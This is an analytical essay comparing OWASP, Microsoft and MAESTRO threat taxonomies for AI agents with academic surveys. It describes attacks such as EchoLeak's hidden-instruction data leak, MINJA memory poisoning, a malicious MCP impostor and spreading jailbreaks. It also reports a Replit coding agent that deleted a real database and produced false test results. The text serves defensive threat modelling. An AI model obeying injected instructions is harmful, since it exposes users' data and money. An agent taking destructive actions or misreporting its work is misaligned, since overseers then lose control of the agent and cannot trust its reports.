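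MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method that Ken Huang wrote in 2025 for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It divides a system into seven architectural layers. OWASP calls it an extension of STRIDE, an older checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but chose not to organise its own guide around it, because formal methods can put off newcomers and because MAESTRO also covers threats to ordinary software and machine learning.

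Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, wrote its taxonomy for security professionals and machine learning engineers. It covers safety as well as security, and mainly divides failures into those that are new with agents and older ones that agents make worse. Earlier academic work by He and colleagues similarly separated agent-specific threats from inherited ones. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of tests on deployed agents.

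### Matching the categories

The table compares OWASP's categories with the academic ones by definition as well as by name. The last two rows are threats from the longer guide that don't have their own entry in the Top 10.

| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Threats in OWASP's guide | Closest academic category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 | Goal hijacking (Deng; Gan) | Close |
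| ASI02 Tool misuse | T2 | Tool abuse (Chhabra); functional manipulation (He) | Close |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9 | Authority amplification (Xu); unauthorised actions (Kim) | Weak |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T17 | Ecosystem layer (Chu); supply chain threats to action (Deng) | Close |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | Unauthorised actions (Kim) | OWASP splits |
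| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | Memory poisoning (Kim); memory layer (Chu) | Close |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12, T16 | Coordination layer (Chu); protocol vulnerabilities (Ferrag) | OWASP splits |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 | Error amplification (Xu) | Partial |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | T10, T15 | Human–agent boundary (Baek) | Weak |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T7, T13 | Misalignment (Deng); reward hacking (Chu) | Partial |
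| No separate entry | T8 Untraceable actions | Governance layer (Chu); oversight and accountability (Baek) | Close |
| No separate entry | T4 Resource overload | Exhaustion of resources (Kim) | Close |

Goal hijacking is the easiest category to match. OWASP attributes it to the lack of separation between data and instructions, which is also the first of Xu and colleagues' six mechanisms. Microsoft uses the term only for instructions that look like part of the task and subtly change the agent's goal without taking the agent over completely. Gan and colleagues' category would include both subtle changes and complete takeovers.

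The match for memory poisoning is also close, though OWASP's category includes both short-term and long-term memory. Chu separates attacks that end with the session from those that continue into later ones. Microsoft now makes a similar distinction with its new category of session context contamination, which covers false material that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps. Either division would be more useful than OWASP's single category to a team deciding how long to keep its monitoring data.

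OWASP's guide uses "tool misuse" for attacks that deceive an agent into abusing tools it has permission to use. It puts deceptive tools under supply chain, and malicious code that an agent generates or runs under a third category. Deng and colleagues put most of these threats under action, while Chu separates installed tools from the results they return. OWASP's division is helpful because an agent can misuse even a tool that a team trusts completely.

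The largest difference concerns prompt injection, which most of the surveys treat as a major category and often divide into direct and indirect. Neither of OWASP's agentic lists has an entry for it, though OWASP's list for language-model applications does. In the longer agentic guide, injection is a means of carrying out at least six of the threats: goal manipulation, deceptive behaviour, memory poisoning, tool misuse, impersonation and user manipulation. A researcher who counted papers by OWASP's agentic categories would therefore have to sort the injection papers by consequence, and many of those papers describe more than one consequence.

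The opposite is true of attacks on groups of agents, which OWASP's guide divides more finely than Chu does. Chu has a single coordination layer, while the guide lists separate threats for poisoned messages, rogue agents, people who exploit delegation between agents, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents.

### Categories without a clear counterpart

The surveys have no good equivalent of identity and privilege abuse. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to call company services directly. The attack bypasses the model, so safeguards on the agent's conversations can't stop it. Kim and colleagues could classify the result as an unauthorised action, but their list of attack vectors doesn't include stolen credentials. Ferrag and colleagues do mention token theft, as a weakness of communication protocols.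 Baek and colleagues could label the attack a violation of authorisation integrity, which describes the damage but not the theft.

Exploitation of human trust is another poor match. In OWASP's example, an assistant reads a hidden instruction and shows its user the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the user trusts the assistant and makes the payment. OWASP's guide also lists a threat in which reviewers receive so many approval requests that they stop checking them properly. Baek and colleagues can mark both attacks as crossing the human–agent boundary, but a user's malicious prompt crosses it too, so the label doesn't show whether the person is the target or the attacker.

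Untraceable actions fall under Chu's governance layer and Baek and colleagues' category of oversight and accountability. On this point, the two academic surveys are closer to OWASP's longer guide than OWASP's shorter agentic Top 10 is, because the Top 10 has no separate entry for untraceable actions.

STRIDE may explain some of these differences. Its six categories include spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, which correspond to OWASP's threats of impersonation, untraceable actions and privilege compromise. OWASP says it followed no particular method, but its contributors would have known these terms from ordinary software security. Many of the surveys began from attacks on language models, which are less likely to involve a stolen password or a missing log entry.

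Two academic categories, bias and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers to many queries), have no entry in either agentic list. OWASP left general threats out of its guide and referred readers to ATLAS and to a taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute. Baek and colleagues also exclude generic model extraction because it works the same way with or without an agent, so its absence has little to do with whether the classifiers were academics or practitioners. Deng and colleagues and Gan and colleagues include bias because their scope is wider.

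The general language-model list doesn't obviously fill this gap either. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the list's ten current titles, none of which refers to bias or model extraction.

### The three test cases under practitioner labels

| Case | OWASP's agentic Top 10 | OWASP's language-model list, 2026 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | Cross-domain prompt injection |
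| MINJA | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning, or prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
| Postmark impostor | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain | No good fit among the new categories |

The first label, goal hijack, is OWASP's own, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as their example of it. The other labels in the table follow from the definitions. Goal hijack describes how the outsider gained influence over Copilot but doesn't cover the leak, so a team would also need the second label from the language-model list.

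OWASP describes MINJA's attack route better than Kim and colleagues or Baek and colleagues do, because their memory-poisoning entries don't include an ordinary user as the attacker. OWASP states that an attacker can poison memory through direct prompt injection, or through shared memory that lets one user affect another, and MINJA combines the two.

MINJA's category in the language-model list is less certain. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the prompt injection entry now also covers effects that persist in memory, but the list still has a separate entry for data and model poisoning.

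The Postmark impostor fits OWASP's supply chain threat, which covers malicious tools that attackers use to obtain data. It doesn't fit Microsoft's new category of agentic supply chain compromise, in which a component injects natural-language instructions "without touching any binary". Microsoft would class the impostor as a traditional compromise because it delivered malicious code, even though its target was an agent's email tool. Microsoft's category for abuse of MCP and plugins is a closer fit, but most of its examples also involve text that misleads the model. A team that tested only for Microsoft's new categories could miss the impostor, although the mitigations Microsoft recommends, such as locking each tool to a specific version and monitoring changes, would apply to it.

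OWASP's labels can also be hard to apply consistently to real incidents. OWASP released the Top 10 and the current version of the guide in the same month and says it synchronised them, but the documents classify at least two incidents differently.

| Incident | OWASP's guide | Launch post for the Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q: an attacker added a destructive prompt to Amazon's coding agent, and Amazon released it unknowingly | Supply chain | Tool misuse |
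| Replit: a coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results | Supply chain | Rogue agents |

Both labels for Amazon Q are reasonable, since one describes how the prompt got in and the other describes the instructions it contained. The supply chain label for Replit is harder to defend, because OWASP doesn't describe a compromised component from a supplier. It blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and prompts that nobody had validated.

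The guide is also inconsistent about whether some threats need an attacker. Its summary table defines misaligned and deceptive behaviour as arising without direct malicious input, but the longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. Two people who read different pages could disagree about whether an attack on an agent's goals belongs in that category.

### Two models with seven layers

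MAESTRO and Chu's model both have seven layers, but only the first is the same in both.

| Number | Chu | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation | Foundation models |
| 2 | Cognitive | Data operations |
| 3 | Memory | Agent frameworks |
| 4 | Tool execution | Deployment and infrastructure |
| 5 | Coordination | Evaluation and observability |
| 6 | Ecosystem | Security and compliance |
| 7 | Governance | Agent ecosystem |

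Chu's layers follow what an agent does: reason, remember, use tools and work with other agents. MAESTRO's layers are closer to how a company builds and runs a system, where different teams may look after the data, the servers and the monitoring. If someone reported a problem "at layer 3", a reader of Chu would check the memory store, while a reader of MAESTRO would check the software framework used to build the agent.

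Some layers match but are numbered differently. Chu's memory layer largely falls within MAESTRO's data operations, which include the databases that an agent searches. Chu's governance layer covers much of what MAESTRO divides between observability and compliance. The two models use "ecosystem" differently, however. Chu uses it for the tools, packages and models in place before the agent starts, whereas MAESTRO's agent ecosystem is the setting in which finished agents deal with users, businesses and each other. The Postmark impostor would count as an ecosystem attack in Chu's model because someone installed it, but the shared word alone wouldn't justify classifying it that way in MAESTRO.

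Each model also has a layer that the other lacks. Chu's model has no layer for servers and networks, so a break-in to the machine running an agent would be hard to classify. MAESTRO has no separate layer for an agent's reasoning, which Chu distinguishes from the trained model. The two differ partly because Chu wanted to cover only threats that come from the design of agents. A company would probably need something like MAESTRO's infrastructure layer whichever model it chose, because attackers can reach an agent through its server, as they can any other program.

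### Chu's test of OWASP's labels

Chu argues that labels such as OWASP's lead defenders to put controls in the wrong place. As evidence, Chu presents a table of five attacks that lists each attack's OWASP label, the defence Chu derives from the label, and the defence Chu derives from the layer. If two attacks share a label but need different controls, the label is a poor guide to choosing them.

The labels come from OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications, and their meanings have changed since. LLM07 meant Insecure Plugin Design in 2023, System Prompt Leakage in 2025, and Misinformation in the current list. Chu gives the year in the table's caption but refers in the main text only to the "OWASP LLM Top 10", so a reader with a newer edition would look up the wrong risk. Chu searched for papers until April 2026, four months after OWASP published its list for agents.

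The next table adds the closest label from OWASP's current lists.

| Attack | Chu's label, from the 2023 list | Closest current label | Chu's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark impostor | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | ASI04 Supply chain | L6 Ecosystem |
| Code execution in GitHub Copilot through project files | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | ASI05 Unexpected code execution | L4 Tools |
| PoisonedRAG, which poisons a document store | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | L3 Memory |
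| A jailbreak that agents pass on to each other | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | L5 Coordination |
| GCG, an automated search for text that defeats a model's safety training | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt injection | L1 Foundation |

Under the current labels, no two of the five attacks share a category. Chu's examples therefore support criticism of OWASP's 2023 list, which was written for language-model applications in general, but they don't show the same fault in OWASP's work on agents.

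Chu also writes in the table's caption that the last three attacks share LLM01, but PoisonedRAG is labelled LLM03, so only two do. Chu promises a comparison with MITRE ATLAS, but the table contains no ATLAS labels, so it provides no evidence about ATLAS. Chu writes that OWASP labelled the Postmark and Copilot attacks as LLM07, but the Postmark attack happened in 2025, when LLM07 had a different meaning. According to the caption, the label is Chu's interpretation wherever OWASP's documents don't mention an attack.

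Two of the defences are also doubtful. For the Postmark impostor, Chu derives "audit npm deps" from the OWASP label, meaning a team should check the outside packages it uses. Reading the code carefully could have revealed the extra line, but Chu's fingerprint check would miss it once the team had approved the new version. For GCG, Chu rejects a perplexity filter because the attack supposedly keeps its text natural, but Chhabra and colleagues say such text is often gibberish. The objection would apply better to AutoDAN.

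The current Top 10 contains a better example of Chu's claim that one OWASP label can cover attacks that need different controls. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate the supply chain category with an exploit of GitHub's MCP server, apparently the same attack that Ferrag and colleagues call Toxic Agent Flow. The server was genuine, and the harmful instructions were in a message that an outsider had posted on GitHub. The Postmark impostor, which has the same label, was a dishonest server that gave the model no instructions. Checking who had published the software might have exposed the impostor, but GitHub's server would have passed. Limiting what the agent could do after it read a stranger's message would have helped against the GitHub attack, but not against the impostor.

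OWASP could reply that a risk list serves a different purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the Top 10 lists as a way for developers, data scientists and security professionals to improve and prioritise their security. A company with a small budget first has to decide whether to work on its suppliers or its agent's memory. It can decide where each control goes once it has a diagram of its own system. Microsoft similarly presents its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It asks builders to consider, for each category, whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

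This reply is only partly convincing, because OWASP does offer advice about controls. Sotiropoulos and colleagues promise "actionable mitigations", and readers will expect the advice under a label to suit the attacks that the label covers. But OWASP's entries contain much more than the single defence that Chu derives from each name. For three of the five attacks, OWASP already recommends something close to Chu's own solution:

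- For supply chain attacks, it recommends a verifiable inventory of the agent's components, as Chu does for the Postmark impostor.
- For code execution, it recommends a sandbox, as Chu does for Copilot.
- For poisoned messages between agents, it recommends cryptographic authentication, much like the authentication that Chu wants for the spreading jailbreak.

A builder who reads the whole entry will find these controls, but will still have to work out which ones apply to a particular attack. Chu's layers are more useful for that step, and OWASP's categories are better for deciding earlier which risks to examine.

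### Shared vocabulary

The close matches in the first table are weaker evidence than they appear, because academics and practitioners borrow from each other. Kim and colleagues took some of their search terms from risks that OWASP had defined, including prompt injection and memory poisoning. They also consulted OWASP's language-model list and MITRE ATLAS for their taxonomy, and mapped their seven design dimensions to both. Their survey and OWASP both treat memory poisoning as a category partly because the survey began with OWASP's term.

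Baek and colleagues kept the OWASP and ATLAS frameworks more separate from the academic studies. They used the frameworks for terms and attack patterns that peer-reviewed papers might not yet cover. This makes it easier to tell which threats rest on published research, though the names a framework uses can still influence what researchers look for.

Practitioners also borrow from academics. OWASP says its taxonomy draws on academic research and on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and companies. The guide's category of rogue agents includes "infectious backdoors", in which one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others, and the guide refers readers to a research paper for more scenarios.

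The practitioner frameworks aren't independent of each other either. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's guide, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team, Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, were on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic Top 10. The 2026 language-model list also includes OWASP's mappings to ATLAS, NIST's work and the agentic Top 10. These mappings help a company that uses one framework understand another, but they aren't evidence that the frameworks reached the same categories independently.

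## Where research attention and practitioner priorities differ

Researchers and practitioners name many of the same threats, but they use different evidence to decide which ones matter. Researchers measure how often an attack works in a test. OWASP asks practitioners which risks they consider most serious. Since August 2026, it has also counted recorded incidents for its list on language-model applications. OWASP seems to pay more attention than researchers do to stolen identities, excessive permissions and dishonest suppliers. Both groups rank prompt injection at or near the top, although it accounts for surprisingly few of the recorded incidents.

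### Thirty papers sorted by OWASP's questions

In *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) wanted to adapt NIST's general security framework to agents, and first reviewed the threats and defences that researchers had studied. They sorted academic papers by the questions in OWASP's agentic guide, which allows a fairly direct comparison between research attention and practitioner priorities.

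In August 2025, the survey searched three academic databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science), once for threats and once for defences. The searches found 337 records, 186 for threats and 151 for defences, and removing duplicates left 203. The survey accepted only peer-reviewed work and excluded general research on language models. Screening titles and abstracts ruled out 151 records and reading the full texts ruled out another 22, which left 30 papers, all from 2024 or 2025.

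OWASP's guide has six questions about an agent, but the review by Metin and colleagues has only four groups. They give no total for each group, so the table counts each paper once, in the group where the review first discusses it.

| OWASP's question about the agent | Threats under that question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | Goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour, untraceable actions | 9 |
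| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning, cascading hallucinations | 5 |
| Does it use tools? | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, code attacks, protocol abuse, supply chain | 10 |
| Does it depend on authentication? | Identity spoofing | No group |
| Does it need people to take part? | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users | No group |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages, rogue agents, people exploiting delegation | 6 |

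Metin and colleagues mainly describe human oversight as too slow to control agents, and they suggest using other agents as monitors. OWASP is also concerned that an attacker might deliberately overload the human reviewer.

Some threats within the four groups are missing too. The ten tool papers cover subjects such as indirect injection and code execution, but the review mentions none on privilege compromise, resource overload or the abuse of protocols such as MCP. Together with the threats in the two missing groups, that leaves six of OWASP's 17 threats without a paper. If each of the 30 papers had fallen on one threat at random, about three threats would have had none:

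17 × (16/17)³⁰ ≈ 2.8

Chance could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. At most one paper, AgentPoison, covers the supply chain, and Metin and colleagues cite it as evidence that an attack can start in a trusted outside data source. They draw on two works outside their 30 papers for advice on access control.

Their search terms may also have contributed to the gap, because they include "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "backdoor attack" and "poisoning", but not "identity", "access control" or "supply chain". The search could have found a study of stolen credentials only if the study used a more general word, such as "vulnerability" or "misuse". Chu's search had the same weakness, so the two reviews together are weaker evidence of neglect than they might seem.

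The largest group of attacks in the review involves tools, so research on agents isn't confined to attacks on the model. But most of these attacks work by giving the model misleading or malicious text. None, as the review describes them, begins with a stolen password or a malicious software package.

### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP used different methods for its agentic guide and its agentic Top 10. For the guide, OWASP drew a diagram of a typical agent and used it to identify threats. Many of the guide's scenarios are hypothetical, and the numbers T1 to T17 don't rank the threats by how common they are. A board of experts reviewed the Top 10.

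OWASP ranked the risks in each earlier edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications solely by a vote of hundreds of practitioners, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). For the 2026 edition, it gave the vote a weight of 75% and incident data a weight of 25%. OWASP (2026) describes this as testing expert opinion against thousands of real incidents.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explained the procedure to ReversingLabs, a software-security company. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records by content, and found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to categorise. Wilson said this was the first time the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

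The project leads gave the vote most of the weight because, as Help Net Security quotes them, "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. The incident data still moved a risk up or down when it differed sharply from the vote.

The next table shows how the two kinds of evidence compared for four risks, based on the accounts by Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti.

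| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident data | Rank in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1, then 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close to the incident data | Close to the vote | 2, then 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | High | High | 6, then 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9, then 7 |

The 75% and 25% weights can't be a simple average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the incidents, so its average would be at least

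0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Averaging the ranks would put a risk that came second or third in both the vote and the incident data ahead of prompt injection. Yet sensitive information disclosure stayed behind prompt injection, even though it ranked similarly in both. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, which would give more weight to a large lead in the vote, or it may have allowed for attacks that never reach a public database.

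The list that uses incident data is not mainly about agents. The project leads say that once a model becomes an actor with tools and a memory, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". Excessive agency links the two lists, but its place in one doesn't show how the ten agentic risks compare.

According to Claw Times, OWASP published a round-up of eight major incidents involving agents in April 2026 and matched each with categories from both lists. In one of them, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, so the AI was a tool of the attack rather than its target. Eight cases can illustrate the categories, but they are too few to rank all ten.

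### Success rates and incident counts

An experiment and an incident list can disagree without either being wrong. The number of incidents in a public record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public

An experiment measures only how often an attack succeeds, under conditions the researchers choose. The number of public records also depends on how often attackers try the method and what share of their successes become public. Suppose attackers try one method 100,000 times, it works 1% of the time, and a tenth of the successes become public. Suppose they try another method 400 times, it works half the time, and half the successes become public. Both methods produce 100 records, although researchers would measure success rates of 1% and 50% in a laboratory.

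OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections in public databases to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer clean examples are recorded. This is plausible, but the ranking doesn't test it. OWASP treats the low count as compatible with ranking prompt injection first, and a high count would have supported the same rank.

It also depends on whether "defence" means detecting injections or limiting what a fooled model can do. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Zhan and colleagues' success with attacks adapted to each defence suggests the same. If detection is falling behind, it probably isn't what keeps the number of incidents low. Limits might still explain the low number, because an injection that succeeds but causes no damage may never be reported.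 OWASP could test this by comparing organisations with strict and loose limits, or by collecting data on blocked attempts.

The low count for prompt injection could also partly reflect how incidents were classified, though this is conjecture. An injection that leaks data might be filed under sensitive information disclosure, and one that makes an agent delete files under excessive agency. EchoLeak's official entry lists it as command injection. If the classifiers sorted such records by their consequences, prompt injection would look rare even if it had started many of the incidents.

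Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it low, perhaps because they still pictured a chatbot giving someone a wrong answer. The project leads argue that a wrong answer now often leads to a wrong action, because software uses the model's output to call tools or authorise decisions. This supports Kim and colleagues' decision to include the model's own mistakes when an agent acts on them.

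Misinformation's rank may also depend on which databases OWASP used and how many records it took from each. Vulnerability databases mostly list software flaws, so wrong answers are more likely to appear in the AI-harm database.

The "incidents" in these records can also include flaws that nobody has exploited, since a vulnerability database may list them too. EchoLeak has an entry, but Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, is therefore only partly right when he says that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incident data shows what has caused real harm.

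### Speed and its costs

Practitioner lists can respond to events faster than reviews of published research. Metin and colleagues finished their search in August 2025 and presented the paper at a conference in late November. The malicious version of the Postmark impostor appeared in September, so their search couldn't have found it. They acknowledge that new threats may have emerged since the search.

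OWASP's December 2025 guide covers supply chain attacks as threat T17. A few pages before that entry, however, the guide still says that it has not added a supply chain threat because the language-model list already has one. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier version. If so, Metin and colleagues, who cite the guide as of August, may have used an edition without T17. The exploit round-up came out even faster, three days after the period it covered.

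Speed also has disadvantages, such as the leftover sentence and the conflicting labels for the Replit incident. Frequent changes to the categories also make it harder to compare one year with the next. For example, improper output handling, the risk from using a model's answer without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026, but OWASP also widened the category. It now includes programs that automatically load outside content named in an answer, which is how EchoLeak sent data out.

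Patel says this risk fell in the ranking because other risks became more urgent. One risk can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so a lower rank doesn't show that attacks became less frequent or less damaging. Shares of research papers have the same limitation. If the number of papers on memory attacks doubles while the number on jailbreaks triples, the share for memory attacks may fall even though researchers are paying them more attention.

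### Testing the usual explanations

The best-supported explanation for the different priorities is that practitioner guides and academic surveys have different purposes. OWASP's readers have to deal with a stolen access token whether or not it raises an interesting research question. A survey such as Baek and colleagues' leaves out some threats because those threats work the same way without an agent.

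But this can't be the whole explanation. Metin and colleagues also write for organisations that use agents, and they started from OWASP's questions, yet their review has no group for identity. Either researchers had published little peer-reviewed work on identity or their search didn't find it. A new search with terms such as "credential theft" and "access control" would help show which.

Another common explanation is that researchers have an incentive to publish new attacks, since a clever jailbreak may be easier to publish than a study showing that companies give agents too many permissions. This is conjecture, and the surveys give mixed evidence. Most of the reproducible studies that Baek and colleagues selected don't evaluate a defence, but Kim and colleagues found more papers on defences than on attacks. A better test would compare the papers submitted to conferences with those accepted.

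Practitioners have incentives too. When OWASP announced the new list in September, it welcomed four sponsors and included statements from security companies about the need for controls on agents. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on protecting a model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. This may well be good advice, and David C, who works for a government agency, recommends something similar. There is no evidence that commercial interests changed the vote, but they are as plausible an influence as academic careers.

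Practitioners don't all agree about permissions either. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, argues that restricting agents will make them less secure because they need freedom to find and repair their own faults. He would rather improve the feedback agents get from their failures than add approval steps. This might help with honest mistakes, but it's a weak defense against an attack like EchoLeak, in which the data may be stolen before anyone receives feedback. An agent could also be allowed to repair its own software but not to send confidential files to strangers.

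A third explanation is that companies know about incidents they can't discuss publicly. This doesn't explain OWASP's incident data, which comes from public databases that researchers can search too. Practitioners' experience of private cases might explain part of the vote, but that is also conjecture. If it does, that experience must have differed sharply from the public record on both prompt injection and misinformation. OWASP could check this by asking voters whether they had personally dealt with each risk.

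### What each kind of evidence misses

Incident lists contain only what someone noticed and reported, while research papers describe what researchers could build or study and then publish. The three test cases show how much can be missing from either source.

Both sources include EchoLeak, but neither shows how many attackers have tried something similar. The Postmark impostor became known through a security company, not a research paper. It used no new way of fooling a model and had no success rate to measure, so experimenters had little to study. The public record still doesn't show how many emails it copied.

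MINJA, a memory-poisoning attack, is known only from experiments, so it adds nothing to incident counts, but attackers could have used it undetected. Suppose a hospital's assistant returned another patient's prescription because of a poisoned memory. The doctor would see a wrong answer and might report it as an ordinary mistake by the model. Unless somebody traced the stored records to the attacker's questions, the case could enter an incident database as misinformation. Some incidents in that category could therefore be undetected attacks, but nobody can tell how many without the agents' memory records and logs.
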